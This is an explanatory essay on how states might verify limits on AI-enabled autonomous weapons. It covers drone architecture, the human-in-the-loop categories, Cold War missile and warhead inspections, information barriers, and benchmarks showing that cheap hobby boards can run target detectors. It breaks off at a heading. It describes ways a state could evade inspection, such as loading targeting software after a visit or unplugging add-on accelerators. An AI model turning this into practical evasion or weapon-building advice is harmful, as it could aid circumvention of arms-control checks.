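# Verifying AI arms control by inspecting chips and hardware in weapons

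## What an inspector would have to establish

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps an obligation it has accepted. States have long verified limits on missiles and chemical weapons. Since 2014 they have also discussed whether to limit lethal autonomous weapons in United Nations talks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, defines these as weapons that use sensors and computer algorithms to identify a target independently and attack it without manual human control. If states agreed on limits, one way to check compliance would be to send inspectors to examine the weapons' chips, wiring and perhaps software.

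In arms control, verification usually means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying. This definition comes from a UN panel of government experts, and Ola Dahlman, a specialist in verifying nuclear test bans, quotes it in *Arms control verification* (2010), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. A 2024 working paper on space security at the United Nations divides the work into monitoring, technical analysis and a final judgement, which is political as well as technical. Software engineers use the same word for checking that a program behaves as expected. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), one of the few detailed proposals for inspecting weapons for AI, uses it only in the arms control sense.

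### One drone and its parts

A drone that carries one small bomb might have a camera that films the ground and sends the pictures to a processor, the drone's main computer. A smaller computer, the flight controller, reads the motion sensors and sets the speed of the motors. A radio link carries video to an operator and commands back to the drone. The weapon release is little more than a clamp with an electrical switch that drops the bomb when it receives a signal.

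In a remotely operated attack, the processor compresses the video and passes it to the radio. The operator watches a screen some kilometres away, chooses a truck and presses a button. The command carrying that human decision travels over the radio link and through the processor to the release. The physicist Jürgen Altmann writes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that some types of armed drone take off, land or follow a path by themselves, while human operators assess the scene and decide what to attack.

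Suppose the owner now loads a machine-learned model onto the processor. For each frame, the model returns a few boxes with labels and scores, such as "truck, 0.93". A few lines of ordinary code compare the score with a threshold and send the release signal if it is high enough. The clamp receives exactly the same signal as when the operator pressed the button, although nobody on the ground has chosen anything. Altmann thinks speed is probably the strongest reason for militaries to want this, since an onboard computer can react within fractions of a second, while a remote operator needs seconds for the link and perhaps minutes to think. The Congressional Research Service adds that such weapons could work where the enemy has cut or degraded communications.

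The drone can also use AI for other tasks. A model might steady the picture, match the terrain to a stored map or choose radio frequencies that avoid jamming. Each of these is an AI function, meaning a task in the weapon that a machine-learned model performs, and most of them are unrelated to killing anyone. Mittelsteadt notes that weapons in general are made up of subsystems, each often with its own algorithms, and that an operating system coordinates them. A weapon can therefore contain no AI, one AI system or many.

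All of these models were trained elsewhere before being loaded onto the drone. In training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers using a great many examples. The result is a file of numbers, which is then put on the weapon. Running that file on new pictures is called inference, and Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that it generally takes much less computing than training. An inspector at an air base can therefore hope to find only what is used for inference: the file, the software around it, and perhaps an AI chip, which is a processor (or part of one) built to run such models fast.

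Diplomats and soldiers classify weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. In US usage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a weapon with a human on the loop picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further intervention. These terms describe who decides, not whether the weapon uses AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) counts some "fire and forget" guided missiles as having a human in the loop, because a person identified the target before launch. By the same reasoning, our drone has a human in the loop if the operator marks the truck and a model then tracks the truck and steers towards it after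 the radio link is lost.

The inspector's main difficulty is that hardware may not show whether a weapon is autonomous. Altmann observes that the same physical drone could be remotely controlled or autonomous, and that the only difference would be whether its control software requires a remote command for an attack or lets the onboard computer order one. An inspector who opened one of each could find the same camera, processor and clamp. Lamberth and Scharre make a similar point about weapons in general, noting that an autonomous vehicle's sensors may be visible but the algorithm that uses them may not be.

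### Four kinds of rule

What the inspector must show depends on what the states have promised, and the possible promises require very different evidence.

The most sweeping rule would ban AI from the weapon entirely. The inspector would then have to show that no part that computes contains AI, including the camera module, which may have its own processor. Dahlman's distinction in UNIDIR's volume applies here: it is fairly straightforward to check that a state's declaration is correct, and far harder to check that it is complete. Lamberth and Scharre see an earlier problem, which is that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas" because people disagree about what AI is. Software can lock on to a patch of contrast in an image without any learning, and a small neural network can do the same job. A treaty could ban only machine-learned models, but the inspector would then have to tell learned numbers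 in a file from numbers that an engineer typed in.

A narrower promise would let AI fly the drone but not control critical functions. Mittelsteadt uses that term loosely for functions that regulators believe humans should control, above all the decision to use force. The inspector would have to establish which parts can send a signal to the release and where those parts get their orders. In Mittelsteadt's example, the inspector opens the subsystem that deploys the weapon and leaves the fuel management shut. If orders arrive from a closed part of the drone, AI might be issuing them, so the inspector cannot clear the weapon. The owner reveals much less of the weapon this way, provided its design keeps its parts separate. On the simple drone above, every order to the release passes through the same processor that runs almost everything else, so the inspector would have to examine the software.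 If a model proposes the truck and a tired operator presses "yes", a person has released the weapon, but it is debatable whether a person selected the target, and no wiring diagram can settle that.

Altmann favours regulating conduct by requiring a responsible and accountable human to control every attack. Evidence of compliance would have to show what the operator saw, what the operator ordered, and when the weapon fired. Examining a drone in storage would provide none of this evidence. That rule alone would also allow autonomous software on the processor if it went unused.

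States would still have to settle how much human control is enough. According to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, several states have pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle, while the United States holds to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what the term means. An inspector could learn from a log that four seconds passed between the picture and the command, but couldn't determine whether that was "appropriate" unless the treaty gave a number.

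The remaining option is to ban a whole class of weapon that anyone can recognise from outside, whatever software it runs. Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, because bomb bays, machine guns and hard points (the fixings under a wing or fuselage from which bombs hang) show that a vehicle can carry weapons. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small drones that hunt people. States could prohibit all weaponised small drones instead of trying to permit only the "dumb" ones. Several Cold War treaties set a precedent by limiting or banning whole classes of missile, rather than only forbidding states from arming them with nuclear warheads. A class ban would also give inspectors a familiar job. Ifft, writing on nuclear treaties, calls counting defined objects such as missiles probably the most basic and common verification task.

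This approach would require states to give up weapons they already value. Altmann counted around 40 countries with armed drones in 2024 and expected none of them to give theirs up soon. Small drones also show weaker outward signs of being armed. A hobby drone with a grenade taped underneath has no bomb bay, and removing the grenade makes it a civilian object again.

### How much certainty is enough

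No inspection regime catches everything, so negotiators need some idea of what would be good enough. US ambassador Paul Nitze gave the best-known answer at the Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of US and Soviet missiles. He said that if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it in time to respond effectively and so deny the other side the benefit. Hafemeister quotes him in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, a physicist's account of how Washington judged Soviet compliance. Krass, writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, had drawn nearly the same standard in 1985 from almost 40 years of arms control.

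The standard tolerates small violations, as its defenders admitted. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the deputy director said that nobody could guarantee the Soviets had not hidden a missile somewhere. Only a right to inspect any place at any time, with no refusals, offered hope of such a guarantee, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on its own territory. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being detected, and the missiles would not be a significant force without that work.

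This argument is much weaker when applied to the drones. A state with a legal fleet of remotely operated drones has already tested the aircraft, trained the crews and built the bases openly. An illegal fleet would differ only in its software, which the state can load after the inspectors leave. The state would still have to develop and test that software, and test flights might reveal something, though from a distance they would look much like permitted ones. The state could also go very quickly from one altered drone, which is hardly a militarily significant violation, to a thousand, which may well be.

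In 1992, during the hearings on the START treaty on strategic nuclear arms, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added a stricter demand, that a regime should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. A more modest aim is to leave a would-be cheat unsure of getting away with it. General John Shalikashvili, in a review of the nuclear test ban treaty that Dahlman quotes, argued that verification has value even where detection is doubtful, so long as a potential evader "lacks certainty about the likelihood of discovery". Mittelsteadt adopts both aims but concedes that a state with enough will and resources could probably get around any of his mechanisms. Deterring cheats this way also requires clear consequences for those who are caught, as Dahlman insists.

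### The Commission's verdict

The most quoted official opinion on verification comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government. In its 2021 final report, the Commission wrote that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". The statement appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, as part of a recommendation for research. The Commission expected that binding limits would probably need effective verification, and it wanted the Departments of Defense and Energy to lead the design of suitable technology. It also opposed a global prohibition of autonomous weapons. Altmann remarks that opponents of arms control have sometimes used alleged unverifiability as a pretext, but this charge fits the Commission poorly because it asked the government to help make verification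 possible.

The verdict is too broad, since an inspector can check a ban on armed drones with bomb bays by looking for bomb bays. But even people who want a treaty largely accept it for rules that depend on software. Altmann, who argues that a ban is verifiable, calls it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone seen at an inspection could not attack autonomously, and would therefore check human control after the event. Mittelsteadt is more hopeful about inspecting the weapon itself, but describes his proposals as possibilities that engineers have yet to work through. The Commission's brief to researchers also doesn't quite match what an inspector needs to establish. It asked for ways to give other countries confidence that a weapon "is working as intended" without revealing sensitive details, but an autonomous drone that hits its intended target is working as intended and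 may still break the treaty.

### Four questions for any check

Whether a proposed check would help depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What does it detect?
2. What does it miss, and what does it wrongly flag?
3. What secrets does it expose?
4. How long does its finding stay true?

An inspector usually has to infer a forbidden AI function from indirect evidence, such as a chip, a cable or a changed file. Mistakes in that inference can do harm either by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm. Lamberth and Scharre describe a false alarm in which a state updates a weapon's software on the eve of a conflict, purely to improve performance. A monitor on the weapon reports the change, and other states assume a breach when such a mistake is most dangerous.

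Secrecy limits what an inspector can examine. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see a trade-off in all monitoring, because the openness that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike. With AI, even full access might not help much, because, as Mittelsteadt points out, machine learning produces software that even talented engineers cannot decipher.

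Hashes, which are short fingerprints of data, come up repeatedly as a way to protect secrets and check whether an earlier finding still holds. Mittelsteadt gives the example of the Book of Genesis in the King James Version, 39,808 words long, which a common hash function called SHA-256 turns into a string of 64 characters beginning "675d77". The same text always yields the same string, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the text. An inspector who had examined the drone's software in March could keep only its hash, then compute the hash again in September and compare the two, without taking away any code. If they matched, the software would be the same as in March, including any faults it had then. If they differed, the inspector would know that the software had changed, but could not tell from the hashes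 whether the owner had corrected a spelling mistake in a menu or added a new way to attack.

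## Missile and warhead inspections: what worked and why

Inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty had to tell apart two missiles that looked much the same from outside. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with one. The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk, near the Urals, and went on assembling the SS-25 there. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The official US history of the inspections covers the plant in *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

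### The factory gate

From July 1988 the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the Votkinsk plant, and it kept a team there for 13 years. The inspectors watched the gate day and night and patrolled the fence, but they could not enter the plant. A Soviet team did the same at a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. Between 400 and 500 vehicles came and went each week, and for the first year the Soviet inspectors worked by eye, with a tape measure and a fixed rod for the large loads.

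The check at Votkinsk relied on size. The two governments set out the procedure in the 1989 *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. Railcars shorter than 14 metres passed freely. Soviet officials gave half an hour's notice of any shipment carrying a missile as large and heavy as an SS-20. The inspectors then looked inside the railcar, measured the canister and X-rayed part of the missile. They were checking the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in an SS-20 and 3.07 metres in an SS-25. Each pixel of the X-ray image covered 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference came to about 28 pixels.

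The Soviet side did not want to show the Americans the inside of its newest missile, so the memorandum limited the image to the second stage and a few centimetres beyond it. Within that area, the inspectors received only a strip along the top of the stage and another along the bottom. The strips showed where the straight casing began to curve at each end, which let the inspectors measure its length. The Soviet side could shield the rest of the missile, and it placed radiation sensors on the railcar to check that the beam had stayed within the permitted area. If an image covered too much, the inspectors had to erase it and start again.

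Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a canister to have opened and look at the missile inside. Because the inspectors made the choice, anyone hiding an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister would have risked being caught with every shipment.

The X-ray scanner was still not working at the end of the first year, and in early 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of its data on magnetic tape. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar. According to the official history, the Americans watched the car for more than a week before it and two others left unscanned. The inspectors did get the canister on the first car opened. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and by the end of March the scanner was running under revised procedures. The treaty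 had also set up a standing commission to handle such disputes.

A gate check covers only one plant, so it would miss a missile built in secret elsewhere. But its findings lasted longer than findings about a drone's software would. A missile that left Votkinsk as an SS-25 was still an SS-25 a year later, because nobody could turn it into an SS-20 without rebuilding it.

### Neutrons at the missile bases

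The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a canister there might conceal an SS-20. *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, another chapter of the history on the Federation of American Scientists' site, describes the solution, which was to measure the fast neutrons that nuclear warheads give off. These neutrons pass through the canister wall, and the SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead.

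The two sides first made a reference measurement so they would know what pattern to expect. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type, and the Americans picked two of each. The agreed plan called for readings at 57 points on a half-metre grid under the canister, nine points along the top and seven up one side. The Americans then chose one canister of each type for the Soviet side to open, which confirmed that the reference readings came from the right missiles.

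A routine inspection needed far fewer readings, at most ten beneath the canister and four along the top. The missile passed if every reading fell within 50% of the SS-25 reference. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister and let the inspectors look. Even when every canister on the base passed, the inspectors chose one for the Soviet side to open.

The design tolerated errors. After a false alarm, inspectors took a quick look under the lid instead of making an accusation. They could in principle have missed a violation, since an SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have given readings close to those of an SS-25, but the random opening gave them a chance of catching it. The Americans learned roughly how neutron counts varied around two types of missile, but the detector was too crude to reveal much about how the warheads were built.

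The Soviet side still had to be sure that the American detector was only a neutron counter, and the Americans had to be sure that nobody had altered it. So the Americans brought three detectors into the Soviet Union. The Soviet side bought one of its choice and had 30 days to decide whether to allow that type of detector. It could partly dismantle the other two while the Americans watched, and the Americans could test them afterwards. Between inspections, the detectors stayed in sealed containers in a store that neither side could open alone.

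According to Sandia Lab News, the newsletter of the US laboratory that designed the detector, inspectors under the later START and New START treaties used the same equipment to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. Under the New START rule, quoted by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2023), if the average neutron reading is no higher than an agreed comparison number, the report must record that "the inspected object is, in fact, a non-nuclear object". Because the negotiators had settled in advance what would count as proof of absence, nobody could reopen the argument during an inspection. Neutron readings can miss uranium, which gives off few neutrons. In an exercise in Switzerland, the Princeton programme documented a separate gamma-ray measurement to confirm that no uranium was present.

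In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker of Stanford University finds no known major failure in the INF, START and New START verification systems, which detected the few known serious violations. Undiscovered violations would not appear in this record. Baker also finds that weaker systems failed. International inspectors who focused on the nuclear sites that states had declared repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while under inspection.

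### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

None of these treaties required inspectors to confirm that a particular object was a genuine warhead. Future treaties might, if states agree to dismantle warheads as well as missiles. A crude neutron count would then not be enough, because the owner could hand over a convincing fake and keep the real weapon. But a measurement detailed enough to expose the fake would also reveal the design of a real warhead.

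Physicists' usual answer is the information barrier, a device that makes the sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes how one works. The owner brings in a closed container and says that it holds a warhead. A detector next to it counts the gamma rays coming out and sorts them by energy. The resulting spectrum depends on the materials inside, their mass and their arrangement, so the owner won't let anyone see it. The spectrum goes straight to a sealed computer, which compares it with an agreed standard and turns a lamp green or red.

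The standard can be a list of properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or a template, meaning a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as real. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests getting the template from a warhead that inspectors pick from a missile on active duty, during an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen launch site. A template is harder to cheat than a list, but it contains the secrets that the barrier exists to protect, and someone has to store it between inspections.

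The inspector now has to trust the device's light. Alexander Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that an owner who builds the device and controls the room can make one that "always gives you a green light". If the inspector builds it, the owner has to worry that it secretly stores the spectrum. Specialists call the owner's check for leaks certification and the inspector's check for tampering authentication, and each makes the other harder. Under New START, inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly disassembling it with the inspector present, and stored it in its own building between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls this kind of access a prime opportunity for the host to tamper.

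Modern chips make information barriers much harder to check. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) explains that a barrier is likely to contain circuits with millions of components around 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Nobody can tell by looking at such a chip whether it has an extra circuit that turns the barrier's lamp green on a hidden signal. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that thirty years of work had produced no barrier that both an owner and an inspector would accept.

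### Building the instrument from parts people can check

Kütt and Glaser proposed using a very old computer, and built a working barrier around an Apple IIe from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, drawn its full circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors. It is also hard to believe that anyone in the 1970s planted a fault in a home-computer chip to defeat a future warhead inspection. The machine's low speed and small memory leave hardly any room to hide a cheating program.

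It is still fast enough for the job. The device records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and groups them into twelve bands of energy. It then compares the count in each band, $M_i$, with the template's count, $T_i$:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{(M_i-T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

If the template has 400 counts in a band and the new object gives 420, that band adds 1 to the total. If the object gives 500, the band adds 25. The object fails if the total exceeds a limit, which the two sides would have to negotiate because genuine warheads of one type differ slightly with age and manufacture. In the laboratory, the device detected subtle differences between radioactive sources used in place of a warhead. But it relied on a commercial chip to convert the detector's voltages into numbers, so trusting the processor would not be enough to trust the whole instrument.

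Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier without a processor. It consists of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors. Most are large enough to handle, and all are simple enough to X-ray or cut open. A generator fires a pulse of neutrons at the object, and slower neutrons reach the detector later, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies. The circuit measures time by charging a capacitor at a steady rate. A gate opens when the voltage reaches one preset level and closes when it reaches another. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive while the gate is open, discards the rest, and displays the total on a row of lights. Raw signals that might reveal sensitive information pass through only 15 of the parts. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam also keeps the inspector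 from working out the object's design from the counts.

Kowitt and colleagues used plates of highly enriched uranium as the genuine article and plates of depleted uranium as the fake, and they could tell them apart by the counts. They did not test an actual weapon. They also admit that somebody could swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and they leave open how to check the detector, cables and power supply.

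### Tanks, and who does the inspecting

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited five kinds of equipment: battle tanks, other armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Inspectors mostly had to recognise and count this equipment. The treaty defines a battle tank, for instance, partly by an unladen weight of at least 16.5 tonnes and a gun of at least 75 millimetres calibre that can turn through a full circle. An inspector can check the gun with a tape measure, without knowing anything about the fire-control computer.

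This treaty's many members inspected one another. Its inspection rules appear in a British statute, under *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992). An inspection team could include people from several countries, and an escort team from the host country accompanied it. Nobody could publish the inspection team's findings without consent.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, which came out of a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari at Uppsala University analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals left in place, eight to nine times as often as states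 that inspected each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, relying mainly on continuous monitoring with site visits as a backup. Their data support this only partly, because they record which arrangements states chose but not how well those arrangements detected cheating. Even among the larger treaties, slightly more than half of the mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors. The case for an inspectorate rests more on their practical arguments that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and that a state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

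Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect staffing to be difficult. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures would also go out of date quickly. The researchers put the AI development cycle at 6 to 24 months, whereas the 1997 chemical weapons rules still largely work because those weapons have hardly changed.

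### What carries over to AI

Much of the procedure and equipment used in missile and warhead inspections would also suit armed drones. A treaty could state which compartments the inspectors may open, how much notice they must give and what happens when equipment breaks down. It could also allow them a few random openings a year. The host could buy a copy of the inspectors' instrument and take it apart. An information barrier could read a weapon's software and show only whether it matched a version that both sides had already examined.

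Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the successful inspections all rest on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against an objective standard. Plutonium, for example, always emits neutrons, which a detector can measure. Inspectors have no comparable detector for AI, because no known emission distinguishes a model that picks targets from one that steadies the camera. Fujimoto and Benz look to interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers do, but they judge it too immature to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

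The New START rule can show that nuclear material is absent because one kind of radiation reading covers a whole class of material, whatever its shape. A software template can show that a drone carries the approved program, but not that its other files are harmless, because nobody has a reference for every forbidden model an engineer might write.

Inspectors of AI-guided weapons also cannot avoid modern chips the way Kütt and Glaser did. In a warhead inspection, the untrustworthy chip is in the measuring instrument, so a physicist can replace it with a simpler one. In an AI-guided weapon, the chip is part of what is being inspected, and the owner needs it to be powerful.

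Chips, at least, are physical objects. Baker argues that states could declare their advanced AI chips and let inspectors count and examine them, much as they have done with nuclear material. Baker expects that with enough preparation, including inventing ways to inspect a chip without exposing its owner's data, the main difficulties would be no greater than those nuclear arms control has already managed. But Baker is describing data centres where thousands of specialised chips train large models. A drone may need only one small processor, and counting processors at an air base would not show what software they ran.

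## Searching a weapon for AI chips

Inspectors who are not allowed to read a weapon's software can still open the casing and look at the processors inside. Mittelsteadt proposed this in 2021 as a way to verify limits on AI from hardware alone. The inspectors search a subsystem, such as the one that releases the bomb, for chips made to run machine-learned models. If they find none, and nothing connects the subsystem to AI elsewhere, they presume that AI does not control it. If the treaty banned AI from the weapon entirely, they could search the whole weapon the same way.

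Mittelsteadt thought states would accept a chip inspection more readily than letting someone read their code. Source code shows exactly how a system works, but a chip's sensitive details are mostly invisible to the naked eye, so an inspector could steal little without the time and equipment to analyse it closely. Mittelsteadt admits that this comparison probably leaves out some risks. One is that the markings on a chip can show where it came from. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* reports that the main computer in the V2U, a Russian attack drone, was an American design from Nvidia, despite US export controls, and that most of the other hardware was Chinese. A government that buys chips in defiance of sanctions may not want inspectors to see them.

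Mittelsteadt calls the method "blunt" and suggests using it as a first pass to pick out weapons for closer study. Many false alarms are acceptable in a first pass because the closer study will clear them up. Missed violations are worse because nobody looks again at a weapon that has passed. In the neutron check on Soviet missiles, inspectors guarded against this by having one canister opened even when every reading was normal. A chip search would need a similar safeguard, unless weapons that use AI nearly always contain AI chips.

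### What makes a chip an AI chip

A model that finds trucks in a picture spends most of its time multiplying and adding. Typically the software lays a small grid of learned numbers, perhaps three by three, over one patch of the image. It multiplies each number by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, adds up the nine products and moves on to the next patch. It repeats this over the whole image with many different grids, and then does much the same to the resulting sums.

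Mittelsteadt lists four features that let a chip do this quickly. The Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small Nvidia computer, has all four.

The sum for one patch does not depend on the sum for the next, so a chip can work faster by calculating many in parallel. A general-purpose processor, or CPU, has a few powerful cores that can each do almost anything. The Jetson has six CPU cores and a graphics processor with 1,024 much simpler cores, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* listing.

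A model rarely needs many decimal places, so it can save time by using low-precision numbers. The Jetson can store each number in 8 bits instead of 32, though 8 bits allow only 256 different values. Ultralytics' *Quick Start Guide* for Jetson boards reports tests of an object detector, a model that finds and labels things in a picture. Going from 32 bits to 8 cut the time per image from 7.5 to 3.8 milliseconds and lowered the accuracy score from 0.477 to 0.449, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

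The chip needs fast memory because it must keep fetching learned numbers and pieces of the image. Batra, Jacobson and colleagues (2018) write in *Artificial-intelligence hardware*, a McKinsey market forecast, that reaching memory outside the chip can take 100 times as long as reaching memory on it. The Jetson's main memory can deliver 102 gigabytes a second.

The remaining feature is special circuitry for matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers by multiplying and adding their entries. A multiply-accumulate circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and AI chips contain many of these circuits side by side. The Jetson's graphics processor has 32 tensor cores, Nvidia's name for the blocks that do this work.

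These features aren't unique to AI chips. Graphics processors had many parallel cores for drawing video games before they became popular for machine learning. Mittelsteadt accepts that engineers would have to decide which features define an AI chip. An inspector at an air base would probably rely on the chip's label, and if the label were missing or false, the chip might have to go to a laboratory.

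### The forecast and what happened

The proposal assumes that weapons with AI will need specialized AI chips. Mittelsteadt supported this with a McKinsey forecast, taking it to mean that within five years 70 percent of the chips in AI systems would be ASICs, chips designed for one kind of task. Mittelsteadt wrote that most AI systems built into machines "could clearly be identified by their chipset".

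Batra and colleagues expected ASICs to take about 70 percent of the market for inference outside data centres by 2025, and graphics processors another 20 percent. Inside data centres, they expected CPUs to keep half of the inference market. These forecasts were about commercial buyers, whose choices are a poor guide to what a cheating state would choose. A company making a security camera wants the most speed for its money, but a state hiding an AI function from inspectors would accept a slower chip if the inspectors had agreed to ignore it.

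AI accelerators did spread, but many were built into ordinary processors. The Orange Pi 5 Plus, a hobby computer discussed in the Ultralytics forum question *YOLO26n RKNN inference speed on RK3588 (Orange Pi 5 Plus)*, has a main chip that includes a neural accelerator rated at 6 trillion operations a second. Radxa, another maker of small computers, explains in its *YOLO26n* guide how to run a detector on a similar built-in unit. Ultralytics' software also lets users select the neural accelerator in Intel hardware. Batra and colleagues partly foresaw this. They expected training on devices to use ASICs "built into systems on chips", which put several kinds of processor on one piece of silicon.

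Inspectors who looked only for a separate AI chip would miss accelerators built into other processors. If they flagged every processor with a built-in accelerator, they would flag many ordinary computers, including some whose owners never use the accelerator. Mittelsteadt's list of AI chips also includes graphics processors, and even a cheap hobby computer usually has a small one to drive its screen.

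Models have also become easier to run without an accelerator. Ultralytics reports that the smallest version of its YOLO26 detector runs up to 43% faster on a CPU than the equivalent version of an earlier model, YOLO11. Mittelsteadt warned in 2021 that better design might let AI systems run on CPUs, and that inspection rules would have to be updated to account for this.

### How much computing a target detector needs

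The smallest YOLO26 detector is free to download and recognises 80 kinds of object. It needs about 5.5 billion operations to examine one image 640 pixels across. For video at 30 frames a second, that makes

$$5.5\ \text{billion} \times 30 = 165\ \text{billion operations per second.}$$

Nvidia rates the Jetson Orin Nano Super at 67 trillion operations a second, assuming the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. CNX Software's *$249 NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit targets generative AI applications* gives 33 trillion without that shortcut. At the lower rating, the detector would use half a percent of the Jetson's capacity. Real programs run well below such ratings, partly because one small image cannot keep the whole chip busy. The Jetson processes an image in 3.8 milliseconds, which works out to about 1.4 trillion operations a second. At that speed it can handle 263 frames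 a second, almost nine times what the video needs.

A Raspberry Pi 5, a hobby computer about the size of a bank card, is much slower. In Ultralytics' *Quick Start Guide* for that board, the same detector takes at best 67 milliseconds an image on the CPU alone. That is about 15 frames and 82 billion operations per second, so the Pi could examine every other frame of the video. An Intel Xeon, a general-purpose server chip, processes about 26 frames per second.

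| | Intel Xeon CPU (2.0 GHz) | Raspberry Pi 5 | Jetson Orin Nano Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip used | None | None | Graphics processor with tensor cores |
| Price | – | $65 (2 GB version) | $399 |
| Power | – | Up to 25 W | 7–25 W |
| Smallest detector, 5.5 billion operations | 39 ms (26 frames/s) | 67 ms (15 frames/s) | 3.8 ms (263 frames/s) |
| Largest detector, 194.4 billion operations | 526 ms (1.9 frames/s) | 2,636 ms (0.4 frames/s) | 20 ms (50 frames/s) |

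OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a Linux news site, reported the Pi's price after memory costs rose that February. NVIDIA announced a launch price of $249 for the Jetson, down from $499 for the previous version.

These times leave out preparing the image and sorting the results, so a complete program runs more slowly. Dubinsky (2026), a developer, measured about 150 milliseconds from start to finish for the smallest detector on a Raspberry Pi 5's CPU, or 6.5 frames a second. Ultralytics got its best time with a faster software format. Detection is also much faster on smaller images. In the *YOLO Detection Models Benchmark Report*, an ordinary Intel processor ran the same detector at 78 frames a second on images 320 pixels across. Distant objects are harder to make out at that size, however.

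Dubinsky also fitted the Pi with a small add-on accelerator, which raised its speed to 86.5 frames a second. Raspberry Pi sells its own add-on AI board. An owner could unplug a part like this before an inspection and put it back afterwards, so a drone found to have no AI chip might soon have one again. Replacing a chip soldered to the main board of a large aircraft would take more work. Seals on the casing could help in both cases if inspectors came back to check them.

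Measuring power consumption would not be conclusive either. In a later test, *YOLO26 at ~5 W* (Dubinsky, 2026) found that a Jetson Orin Nano in its lowest power mode drew 4.6 to 5.3 watts, about the same as a Raspberry Pi with an accelerator. A drone's motors draw far more.

### Where a missing chip means something

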